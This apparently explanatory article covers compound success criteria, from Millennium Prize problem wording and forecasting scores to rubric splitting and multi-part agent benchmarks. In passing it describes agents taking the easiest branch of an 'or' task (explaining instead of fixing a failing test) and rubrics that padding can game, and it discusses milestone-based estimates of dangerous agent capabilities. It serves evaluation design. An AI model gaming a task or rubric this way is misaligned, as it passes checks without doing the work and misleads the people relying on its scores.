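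1. For every gauge group that the problem covers (the group of symmetries that defines each version of the theory), a quantum field theory that satisfies the listed axioms exists in four-dimensional space-time.
2. Its operators and short-distance behaviour are those of Yang–Mills theory.
3. It has a mass gap.
4. All these results concern the same theory.

The mass gap condition can pass only if existence does, because only a theory that exists can have a mass gap. Existence can pass without the mass gap and would still be valuable. Jaffe and Witten thought even a detailed construction on a compact space, a smaller goal, would be "a major breakthrough". It is therefore fair to report existence separately, as long as the headline is "existence proved, mass gap open".

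### Navier–Stokes, where any of four statements will do

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, so that the speed becomes infinite at some point after a finite time. The official description by Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

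| Statement | Space | Outside force | What to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| B | Repeating, like tiles | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth |
| C | Infinite | Smooth force allowed | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |
| D | Repeating, like tiles | Smooth force allowed | Some starting flow and force lead to a breakdown |

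A and C could both be true, even though they look like opposite answers to one question. If a flow could break down with no outside force, C would follow, since it allows a force of zero. But a breakdown under a carefully chosen force would leave open whether a fluid can break down without one. Even the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) blurs this distinction by providing for a resolution of the problem "in either direction", which implies that there are only two.

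On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof of C and D. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a group of 10,000 AI agents found the proof and Lean checked it. The opening paragraph of OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), claims that fluid motion under these equations can develop a singularity, a breakdown of this kind, but doesn't mention the outside force. A day later, The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) described C and D as the versions that "amount to a disproof", though they do not disprove A or B.

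Many mathematicians had cared mainly about the case without a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, that "the Clay problem is settled" but that the main problem for the equations is not. Within ten days of the announcement, three other mathematicians had proved that the breakdown disappears without the force, so OpenAI's method cannot be extended to the unforced case. Diego Córdoba, who had helped develop the method of using a force, gave the best defence of the result. He said that including a force makes complete sense because all known fluids are under some kind of external force. But according to Howlett, the force in the proof is so contrived that nothing like it could occur in the real world.

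Howlett calls statement C a loophole, which seems a little unfair to OpenAI because the official description had included the statement since 2000 and its wording is clear. Fefferman offered four statements "to give reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". OpenAI solved the problem as written, and the argument is about whether C and D retain the heart of the problem.

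Two questions would have separated these issues. The first is whether anyone has proved A or B, or found a flow that breaks down without a force. The second, about forced flows, is whether anyone has proved C or D. The answer to the second has been yes since OpenAI's proof in September 2026, which left the first open. The prize could still go to whoever proved any of the four statements, as long as announcements said which one had been proved.

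An agent task with an "or" needs the same care, because an agent that explores many approaches will probably find the easiest branch. Given "Fix the failing test or explain why it cannot be fixed", an agent may write a page of explanation instead of fixing the test. Before keeping an "or", the writer should imagine that every run takes the easiest branch. If that outcome would be disappointing, the easiest branch needs stricter conditions or should be reported separately in the results.

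### The Riemann hypothesis, where the proof is only one condition

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. The hypothesis is proved, but the prize for proving it has further conditions.

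Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, at least two years must then pass, the world's mathematicians must generally accept it, and it must answer the questions in the official description. A qualifying outlet normally has named editors and expert referees. Alpöge instead posted the proof on a personal website, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). "Will someone solve the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026?" could thus mean several things:

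| Narrower question | Answer on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Has a proof checker accepted a proof of the standard statement? | Yes |
| Has a qualifying outlet published the proof? | No |
| Have two years passed since that publication? | No, and the two years have not begun |
| Has the Institute found that mathematicians generally accept it? | No |
| Has the Institute awarded the prize? | No |

The award needs its own row even though the other conditions must be met first. The rules say the Institute "may" award a prize if and only if those conditions hold, so it can still decline to award one. "General acceptance" would normally be too vague for a resolution criterion, but the rules make it usable by letting the Institute alone determine whether a solution has achieved it. Anyone forecasting the prize is therefore forecasting the Institute's decisions, which it makes in private and doesn't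 explain.

Joining these conditions makes sense for a prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls Alpöge's announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and the path from there to rigorous human understanding arduous. According to the statement, the rules are based on two principles, correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding. Lean can verify a 17-million-line proof that nobody has read, but mathematicians learn very little from it until someone works out why it succeeds.

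The word "solved" makes a criterion ambiguous when it covers both a correct proof and official recognition. In September, De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn't officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, attacked Quanta Magazine for a headline stating that AI had solved the problem, when the article added "if the result holds up". The criticism is fair because many people read only the headline. But official recognition is a poor test of whether a problem is solved. Grigori Perelman posted a correct proof of the Poincaré conjecture in papers in 2002 and 2003, but the Clay Mathematics Institute did not award the prize for it, the only Millennium Prize so far, until 2010.

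### Question groups and conditional questions

Forecasting platforms have two tools that make splits like these easy to publish. A question group is a set of related questions on one page. They share a title, background and fine print, but each has its own forecast and its own resolution. A group on Yang–Mills might ask whether, by the end of 2028, a proof checker will accept a proof of:

- the theory's existence
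- the mass gap
- both results for the same theory.

The question about existence could resolve to yes in 2026 while the other two stayed open, and nobody would have to decide whether a partial solution counts. The booking team could use the same format for its migration, with one question for each of the four parts and a fifth for all four in one run.

In a conditional question, forecasters estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Platforms often publish these questions in pairs. For example, one question might be whether the Clay Institute will award the Yang–Mills prize by the end of 2033 if someone proves the mass gap by the end of 2028, and the other whether it will do so if nobody does. When 2028 ends, the platform keeps the question whose condition came true and annuls the other. This separates doubts about the mathematics from doubts about the Institute, which a single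 question about the prize would mix.

The two kinds of forecast are related because the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. In the migration example, the rollback worked in 60 of 100 runs. All 45 full passes are among those 60, so the chance that the other three parts passed, given a working rollback, was 45/60, or 75%. Multiplying 60% by 75% gives the overall success rate of 45%.

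Repairing the rollback script would not necessarily raise the success rate to 75%. The agent may write a good rollback script mainly in runs where it is careful about everything, in which case the runs with a bad script have other faults too. A conditional probability describes what tends to occur together, so the team would need new runs with a repaired script to measure the repair's effect.

Conditions that begin with "if" also need a rule for runs in which the "if" part never happens. Suppose an agent must warn the customer if a payment fails. In 100 runs, the payment fails 20 times, and the agent gives the warning in 5 of those. If the grader passes every run without a failed payment, the pass rate is 85%. If it follows the platforms and annuls this part in those 80 runs, the pass rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%, which is the more relevant figure for a customer whose payment has failed.

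## How bundled conditions change scores

The booking team's agent passed all four parts of the migration in 45 of 100 runs. That figure can't be calculated from the pass rates of the separate parts, which are consistent with anything from 15 to 60 full passes. Multiplying the four rates gives an estimate of 37.

### From the parts to the whole

If the parts are independent, meaning that passing one makes passing another neither more nor less likely, the chance that they all pass is the product of their separate chances. For the migration this is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.367, or about 37 full passes in 100 runs.

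The limits hold whether or not the parts are independent. The agent can't have more full passes than working rollbacks, so the maximum is 60. The four parts failed 10, 15, 20 and 40 times, so the minimum is 15, which occurs if all 85 failures fall in different runs. In general, if *n* parts have pass rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the rate of full passes is at most the smallest of those rates and at least *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1), or 0 if that is negative.

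The same limits apply to forecasts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) collects language models' probabilities for combined events, such as Donald Trump winning the 2024 election and US growth exceeding 3.5% in 2025. If a model gave the growth figure a 20% chance and the combination 30%, its forecasts would be inconsistent however the two events are related, because the combination can't be more likely than the growth figure alone.

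In the team's data, the 85 failures fell in only 55 runs, because 25 runs had more than one. Comparing the counts with what independence predicts shows the pattern:

| Parts passed | Runs observed | Runs expected if the parts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 45 | 36.7 |
| Three | 30 | 44.2 |
| Two | 20 | 16.5 |
| One or none | 5 | 2.5 |

The average run passes 3.15 parts in both columns, but the observed runs cluster at high and low scores. The eight extra full passes could be chance, since a count near 45 in 100 runs typically varies by about five. The shortage of runs that pass exactly three parts is harder to explain by chance.

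A shared cause could make an agent pass both parts more often than the product of their separate pass rates predicts. Suppose that in half its runs an agent studies the old database before it starts, and then passes each of two parts 90% of the time. In the other half it starts without studying the database and passes each part 50% of the time. Each part passes in 70% of all runs, so the product is 49%, but the agent passes both in (81% + 25%) / 2 = 53% of runs. Passing one part can also make passing another less likely, which puts the true figure below the product. For example, a slow, careful copy might be more likely to be complete but also more likely to keep the service down for over five minutes.

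When a task has many parts, a team that wants to know the rate of full passes has to count them, because it can't reliably estimate that rate from the pass rates of the individual parts. Suppose an agent passed each of 27 checkpoints (about the average in OSWorld 2.0) 95% of the time. It would pass all 27 in about 25% of runs if the checkpoints were independent, but the rate could be anywhere from 0 to 95% depending on how the failures overlapped.

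Repeated attempts also create compound conditions. *StructureClaw* (2026), a benchmark for structural engineering, runs three trials of each scenario and counts a trial as a success only if every required check passes. It does not report how often at least one trial succeeds, because that would reward retrying. The score can depend heavily on which measure is reported. If the migration agent's attempts were independent, it would succeed at least once in three tries 83% of the time, but in all three only 9% of the time.

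### Forecasts of compound events

Joining conditions also changes how good a forecaster looks. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event probability *p*. The Brier score is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. The expected score is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for one with a 5% chance.

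Lower scores are better, so a forecaster can improve their score just by answering questions about rarer events. Suppose four independent events each have a 50% chance of happening. A forecaster who knows the right probabilities expects to score 0.25 when asked about each event separately. If the only question is whether all four will happen, the forecaster answers 6.25% and expects to score 0.059. Asking whether at least one will happen, which has a 93.75% chance, gives the same low expected score.

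Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, warns medical researchers about this effect. Being 10 percentage points off worsens a forecast's expected score by only 0.1², or 0.01, while a rise in the event's true chance from 10% to 20% worsens even a perfect forecaster's expected score by 0.07. In Hoessly's simulations, perfect forecasts scored about 0.167 on patients whose risks were spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Forecasts that were 10 points too high scored much better, at 0.064, on another set of simulated patients whose outcomes were easier to predict.

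When an agent rarely passes every part of a task, it is also hard to detect a forecaster who treats a full pass as impossible. If the chance of a full pass is 5%, always forecasting 0% gives an expected Brier score of 0.05, against 0.0475 for the correct forecast. That gap would reach twice its usual random variation only after roughly 300 independent questions. *The problem with the Brier score* gives a starker example, in which a forecast of 0% for an event with a 10% chance scores better on average than a forecast of 25%. It concludes that the Brier score can't be trusted to pick the better forecast. That seems too strong, since 25% is further from the truth than 0% is. But a team deciding whether to keep a backup would be much worse off believing that failure is impossible than overestimating its chance at 25%.

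A simple precaution is to publish the score of a forecaster who knows only the overall frequency. Li, Li and Cong (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* for 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 on, four Claude models released in the second half of that year scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, but giving every question the same probability, the share that resolved to yes, scored about 0.216. The models beat that constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033. A smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast.

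Half of the first 1,000 questions in the benchmark *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) were pairs. For each pair, a model had to give a probability for each of four combinations: both events, only the first, only the second, and neither. Some pairs were practically unrelated, such as a stock market record and Spain winning the World Cup. Others were closely linked, such as a stock market record and a recession.

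The human forecasters never saw the pairs, so Karger and colleagues calculated their answers by multiplying their separate forecasts, as if the events were independent. Even so, the superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) improved from 0.096 on the single questions to 0.076 when the pairs were included. Part of this improvement is arithmetic, because exactly one of the four combinations comes true. A forecaster who says 25% for every combination scores 0.1875, while one who says 50% on each of the single questions scores 0.25. The top score among the best language models of 2024 worsened from 0.122 on the single questions to 0.130 with the pairs included, so these models apparently handled combinations badly.

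ForecastBench has since changed its scoring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) gave scores adjusted for question difficulty, and Epoch AI describes a later version that puts the adjusted score on a scale from 0 to 100%. This kind of adjustment makes it easier to compare forecasters who answered different questions, but it can't show which half of a compound question they got wrong.

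### Multiplying success rates along a sequence

Multiplication is also the basis of a method for estimating success rates that are too low to measure directly. Phuong and colleagues introduced it in 2024 to judge whether AI agents could carry out dangerous tasks, such as acquiring resources or setting up their own infrastructure. If an agent succeeds once in 10,000 runs, a developer has to pay for about 10,000 runs to see one success. The milestone method avoids this:

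1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must pass in order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a state in which all the earlier ones are complete.
3. Run the agent several times from each prepared state. Phuong and colleagues used ten runs.
4. Multiply the success rates.

The chance of success is P(*M*₁) × P(*M*₂ given *M*₁) × … × P(*M*ₙ given *M*ₙ₋₁). The milestones need not be independent, because each rate after the first is measured only over runs that reached the previous milestone. For the migration, multiplying rates measured over all runs gave 37%, but multiplying the rollback's 60% by the conditional 75% gave the true 45%.

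The method saves a lot of runs. Suppose a task has two milestones that each pass 20% of the time, so 4% of full runs succeed. An estimate from 100 full runs has a typical error of about 2 percentage points. An estimate from 100 runs at each milestone has a typical error of 1.1 points and uses about the same resources, because each of those runs covers only part of the task.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that agents could solve often enough for their success rate to be measured directly. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone, and used two grading rules. When a full run counted as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer in the right order, the true rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for one task. When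 only the final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated the rate.

This happened because agents found other ways to the answer. A list of milestones describes one route, and the method does not count any others. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have suited the method, and they expect larger errors for work such as debugging, where an agent could sensibly start with any of several bugs. For a dangerous capability, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high.

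A companion method has a similar fault. At each step, a human expert goes through possible next actions, starting with the one the model rated most probable, and picks the first that seems likely to make progress. The further down the list that action is, the smaller the factor for the step. The method multiplies these factors to estimate the chance of success, but each factor is at most ½, even when the model's first suggestion is right. Ten trivial steps would therefore reduce the estimate to less than one in a thousand. Any score that multiplies over steps needs to be checked for this fault, because a writer can lower the score just by describing the same work in more steps.

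Prepared states can also give misleading scores. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one hidden condition decides every result. Suppose that in 10% of campaigns the agent happens to find the right approach and passes both of two milestones, and otherwise it passes neither. Separate tests from fresh starts show a 10% pass rate for each milestone, and multiplying the two gives 1%. But the agent completes the task 10% of the time, because whatever got it through the first milestone also gets it through the second. Starting the second test from a state that someone else prepared removes this dependence between the milestones.

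Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also reexamined an original result from a four-milestone task called "Implement paper". Two Gemini 1.0 models had failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues put the chance that one complete attempt succeeds below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failed runs to calculate how many tries at individual milestones an agent could have before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. It could have 185 if every failure sends it back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the milestones it has passed. Success criteria for a long task should therefore specify whether an agent may resume from the point of failure, or readers will differ widely in how much the same results reassure them.

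### Bundling among other rubric faults

So far each part has had its own verdict. A compound criterion in a rubric gets a single verdict for all its parts. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, include such criteria in a list of nine rubric faults, the Rubric Failure Taxonomy or RIFT. The list grew out of 255 expert annotations on 85 rubrics. The examples here are for the migration:

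| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Nothing anchors an evaluative word | "The migration is clean" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader must check a fact but has no reference or procedure | "All records are correct", with no checksum |
| Non-atomic | One item contains requirements that a grader could score separately | "Records copied and downtime short: 10 points" |
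| Missing criteria | No item covers something the task requires | Nothing about the rollback |
| Rigid | An item demands more than the task does | "Uses the team's favourite copying tool" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items score the same behaviour | "All tests pass" and "no test fails" |
| Hackability | Padding earns full marks | A point for every line in the log |
| Misaligned | An item grades the wrong objective | "The website loads faster" |
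| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items make up for failing the main one | A correct file name earns as much as a full copy |

The first three make graders disagree. The other six can produce consistent scores that measure the wrong thing.

In RIFT, Aich and colleagues call a compound criterion "non-atomic" unless it has a rule for partial credit, such as one point for each requirement. The usual advice is to split compound criteria. For example, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) takes a criterion that requires a response to name George Washington as the first US president and mention that he served two terms, and splits it into two.

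Compound criteria can also look better than they are. Aich and colleagues took 60 expert-written rubrics, damaged copies in known ways and measured how the copies differed from the originals. Merging criteria in pairs made the remaining items look more relevant to the task, by about 1.5 standard deviations, because a merged item covers more of the task. A team that selects rubrics by the average relevance of their items will therefore tend to choose compound ones. Aich and colleagues suggest always reporting the number of items beside the average.

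Some evidence suggests that splitting criteria helps graders. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Portuguese conversations, builds on an earlier procedure that splits coarse criteria and reportedly made LLM judges more accurate. But that procedure also removes overlapping criteria and flags suspicious ones, so the improvement can't be attributed to splitting alone.

### Splitting the criteria and grading again

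Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, isolated the effect of compound criteria on scores. They took rubrics that physicians and other experts had written for medical questions and looked for items of the form "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". They split an item worth *P* points that listed *N* requirements into *N* items worth *P*/*N* points each. The same grader then judged the same answers again, with the rest of the rubric unchanged.

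An item worth 10 points with four branches shows what to expect:

| Branches met | "Any of" | "All of" | Split into four | "Any of" as a penalty | Penalty, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 2.5 | −10 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

Splitting an "any of" item can only lower the score, and lowers it most when the answer meets exactly one branch. Splitting an "all of" item can only raise it. These effects are reversed for penalties. For example, if an item deducts 10 points for any of four errors, an answer that makes one of them loses all 10 points before the split and 2.5 after it. An answer that meets every branch or none scores the same whether or not the item is split.

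If the four parts of the migration task were worth 10 points in total, the 100 runs would average 10 points under "any of", 4.5 under "all of", and 7.9 if each part were scored separately.

A grader who is stricter or more lenient the second time would move scores for both kinds of item in the same direction. So if "any of" items lose points while "all of" items gain them, a change in strictness can't be the explanation.

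On HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria, splitting "any of" items lowered scores and splitting "all of" items raised them. In the conversations that contained a split "any of" item, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's answers lost 8.4 points out of 100 when the same model graded them and 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 did. GLM-5.2's answers lost 8.2 points. Splitting "all of" items raised the score by 18.9 points in the conversations that contained them. Over the whole benchmark, splitting "any of" items lowered scores by only 3.1 to 6.0 points and splitting "all of" items raised them by only 2.7, because most conversations had no such item.

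Dixit and Hosseini could split 219 "any of" items into their branches. In 52 of these, the answer had met exactly one branch, so splitting the item reduced its score from full credit to a half, a third or less.

For a fair comparison, two common graders, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM-5.3 Flash, then judged six models on the 512 conversations that all six had answered. Splitting "any of" conditions lowered every model's score, while splitting "all of" conditions raised every score. With both kinds split, scores fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points under the first grader and by 0.6 to 2.2 under the second. The ranking of the six models stayed the same under both graders. When a seventh model was added, on a smaller set of conversations, two models 0.3 points apart changed places under one grader.

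The other two benchmarks gave weaker results:

| Benchmark | Share of "any of" items that are penalties | Change after splitting, whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 11% | Down 0.6 to 2.9 points |
| LiveMedBench | 45% | "Any of" alone: down 0.2 to 0.6; "all of" alone: up by about 0.6 or less |
| MentalHealthBench | 53% | From down 0.1 to up 1.8 points |

On LiveMedBench's 2,756 cases, scores moved in the predicted directions, but by less than a point even on the affected cases. This is probably partly because answers met exactly one branch of an "any of" item only about 10% of the time, compared with 24% on HealthBench Professional. The program also split LiveMedBench's items more conservatively.

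MentalHealthBench shows the reversal for penalties. Its 1,215 conversations have 5,262 criteria, 39% of which deduct points. Splitting raised the scores of all four models under one grader and three of the four under the other, again without changing their order. This evidence is limited, because the 95% interval includes zero in five of the eight comparisons. Three benchmarks are also too few to prove that the share of penalties determines whether splitting raises or lowers scores overall. But the effect of splitting a single penalty follows from arithmetic, and the results are consistent with it.

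### How well judges find compound criteria

Compound criteria have to be found before they can be split, and LLM judges did poorly at finding them. Dixit and Hosseini gave five judges an earlier version of RIFT, which listed eight faults. That version treated "misaligned" and "rigid" as one fault, had no entry for weighting, and included "low signal" for rubrics that can't tell good responses from bad ones. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria as non-atomic, while the judge that flagged the fewest flagged 11.4%. Estimates of how many rubrics were hackable ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%.

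The judges also disagreed about which items had a fault. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The average kappa for each fault was between 0.08 and 0.30. When models graded answers against the criteria, their kappa was between 0.74 and 0.88, so they were much better at applying criteria than at finding faults in them. Claude Opus 4.8 also did poorly when Aich and colleagues asked it to name the fault they had planted in a rubric. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

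Searching for "and" or "or" is not a reliable way to find compound criteria. On LiveMedBench, 58.9% of the criteria contain one of these words, but the splitting program treated only 25.8% as compound. Two LLM auditors then reviewed a sample of its splits, and one accepted 73% of them while the other accepted 27%. Dixit and Hosseini therefore estimate that between 7% and 19% of the criteria are really compound. Three RIFT judges flagged 3.8%, 5.6% and 15.9% of the same items. Marking every "and" is a good way to start a review, but because these results disagree so much, a person who knows the task has to decide what each one means.

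Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in interpretation rather than error. On MentalHealthBench, both judges flagged only about 6% of the items containing "at least one of" or "all of". A judge could reasonably read "offers at least one crisis helpline" as a single requirement that an answer can meet in several ways.

Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a change in the score shows that the combining rule matters, but not that the original rule was wrong. Whoever wrote the rubric may have intended "at least one of", and only clinicians can say which version better reflects the quality of an answer. Dixit and Hosseini still advise benchmark authors to write bundled requirements as separate items and divide the points among them.

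That advice goes further than their caveat allows. If the online shop that refunds customers "by card or store credit" gave each method half the points, an agent that made one correct refund would get half marks, and an agent that refunded the customer twice would get full marks. Recording a verdict for each branch and then combining the verdicts by the rule the writer intended is safer. For an "any of" item, the score is 10 if any branch passes, and the team can still see which one did. Dividing the points equally is right only if each branch has value without the others.

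### From single answers to agent runs

The medical experiments graded written answers, but some of their conclusions follow from arithmetic and apply to any set of yes-or-no verdicts, including those on an agent's work. If the verdicts on the parts stay the same, replacing "all of" with equal shares of the points can't lower a score, and replacing "any of" with equal shares can't raise it. For penalties, these effects are reversed. A full pass will also be less common than a pass on the part that passes least often, unless every other part passes whenever that one does.

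Switching from full passes to partial credit can change rankings, although it didn't for the six medical models. Suppose a second agent attempts the migration and passes all four parts in 30 runs and exactly three in the other 70. The first agent ranks higher on full passes, 45 to 30, but the second ranks higher when each part earns equal credit, 82.5% to 79%. The medical models kept their order because none had fewer full passes but a higher partial-credit score than another. Agents may differ more, since one might finish few tasks perfectly but rarely fail badly, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

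The size of the effect is also untested. A written answer can meet an item's fourth condition even if it misses the first three, but an agent that fails early may never reach the later parts. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, describes a test of whether an agent could reuse something it had obtained earlier in the run. Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at this, but checkpoints showed that it usually hadn't reached the state it was supposed to reuse. Splitting such a task into equally weighted items would count one early failure several times. A team testing agents should therefore record "not reached" separately from "failed", which graders of written answers seldom need to do.

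Repeating the experiment with agents would take little work, because many agent benchmarks already check each part with its own script. *StructureClaw* records the result of every check for diagnosis, although the checks earn no partial credit. Anyone with those records could recompute the scores under "any of", "all of" and equal shares without rerunning an agent or judge, and see whether the agents' ranking changes.

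## Choosing how the parts add up to a score

The booking team knows which of the four parts passed in each of its 100 runs. It needs a rule for combining those verdicts into a score, and the choice of rule can change the score by more than 30 percentage points. Most benchmarks use one of four rules.

### Four rules for the same 100 runs

As before, *x*ᵢ is 1 if part *i* passes and 0 if it fails. Each part also has a weight *w*ᵢ, its share of the points. The results below use equal weights.

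| Rule | Score of one run | Average over the 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full pass only | *x*₁ × *x*₂ × … × *x*ₙ | 45% |
| Weighted partial credit | *C* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ) | 79% |
| Pass threshold | 1 if *C* is at least *t*, otherwise 0 | 75%, if *t* is three parts of four |
| Gate, then partial credit | 0 if a gate fails, otherwise *C* | 75%, if copying is the gate |

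A gate is a part whose failure sets the whole run's score to zero. To apply one, the team looks up the ten runs in which copying failed. Five of them had passed one part and five had passed two, so the gate removes 15 of the 315 passes. That leaves 300 out of 400, for a score of 75%.

The threshold also gives 75%, but only by coincidence. It counts 75 runs as successes and 25 as failures, while the gate leaves 90 runs with some credit, and the average over all 100 is 0.75.

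Each number suits a different decision. If the team wants to know whether the agent can migrate a live database with no engineer on hand, it needs the 45%, because any missing part would leave a problem nobody is there to fix. The 79% is more useful to a developer comparing two versions of the agent, since it rises when any part improves. The threshold figure helps the team plan engineers' time, because 75 runs in 100 leave at most one part to repair. The gated figure is useful for comparing agents when unfinished work has value only if the records are safe. With a gate on copying, an agent that does nothing also scores zero, instead of getting half the points for leaving the old service alone.

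The threshold would pass a run that lost customers' records but did everything else. None of these 100 runs did that, but a run in the next batch might, so a team that wants a threshold should combine it with a gate.

How strict a threshold is also depends on the number of parts. With four equal parts, a threshold of 0.95 requires a full pass, because the next score down is 0.75. With 27 equal parts an agent can miss one and still pass, and with 100 it can miss five. A missed part can be the one the user cares about most.

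### What a lower threshold lets through

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing a published experiment or repairing a robot's mapping software. The usual time limit was 90 minutes. After each run, a program checked the files and outputs the agent had left, scored each subtask and combined the scores by weighted partial credit. Subtasks were weighted equally by default, but the final goal was given more weight where a task needed it.

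Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.95 doubled the mean pass rate from 3.2% to 6.4%. About half of the 50 runs that passed at 0.95 had therefore missed something. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks at 0.95 and 19.6% at 1.0. Li and colleagues report both figures but call a task "resolved" at 0.95. A reader who sees only that word would probably assume that nothing was missing.

Ninety runs were near-misses, scoring from 0.75 up to 0.95, compared with 50 that passed. Kimi K2.6 passed none of the 46 tasks but had five near-misses, including one that scored 0.94.

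Partial credit distinguishes between failures that a pass rate counts as the same. Of the 782 runs, 241 scored below 0.05 and 491 scored between 0.05 and the threshold, but a pass rate counts them all equally as failures. With a threshold of 1.0, ten of the 17 models have a pass rate of zero, and a developer could improve one of them for months without seeing that rate change. Mean credit, the average partial-credit score, separates these ten models.

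Partial credit also helps show what went wrong. Of the 124 runs in which the agent stopped before its time was up, 14 had already earned at least 0.75. Seven different models stopped on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Those agents apparently needed to check their work better, whereas an agent that runs out of time at 0.2 needs to work faster.

Li and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between pass rate and mean credit, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order. They take this as evidence that the two measure different aspects of performance. That is probably right, but the correlation makes the difference look larger than it is. Eleven of the 17 models passed two tasks or fewer, so many are tied on pass rate, and ties keep the correlation below 1 even if both measures reflect the same ability. Mean credit isn't precise enough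 to separate every tie. Among the models that passed exactly one task, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.32, and a gap of 0.05 could easily be chance because each model tried each task only once.

### When nearly finished is worth nothing

The argument against partial credit is that a nearly finished job may have no value to the person who asked for it, or may leave them worse off. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 362 command-line tasks, many with workspaces that already contain wrong or outdated entries. In one task, the plan for a product release in Seattle includes an outdated next step. The agent has to remove it, create the correct one and add a matching event to the calendar.

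An agent that adds the new step to a plan but leaves the old one has completed much of the task. But the plan now contains two conflicting instructions, which is arguably worse than one outdated instruction. Lai and colleagues count such a run as a failure in their strict measure but give it partial credit in their other measure. No model fully completed more than about 17% of tasks of this kind. Across a wider group of repair tasks, OpenAI's o3 had the highest mean credit, 68%, but fully completed only 34% of them.

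Whether unfinished work has value depends largely on whether finishing it takes less work than starting again. A migration that lacks only a rollback script is valuable if an engineer can write the script in an hour, but not if the company forbids going live without one and the maintenance window closes before anyone can write it. The same run could be worth three quarters of a migration to one team and nothing to another, so the benchmark's author can't choose a partial score that suits every user.

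The two measures can also disagree about which agent is better. The medical models in the rubric-splitting experiments kept their order when the scoring rule changed, but agents often don't:

| Benchmark | Agent | Full passes | Mean credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% |
| *ClawForge* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 78.7% |
| | GPT-5.3-Codex | 40.6% | 82.4% |

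GPT-5.3-Codex had the highest mean credit of the seven models on ClawForge but came fourth on full passes. Claude Opus 4.6 led on full passes and came fifth on mean credit. Based on these results, a company that wants finished work and one that wants drafts for its staff to complete could reasonably choose different models.

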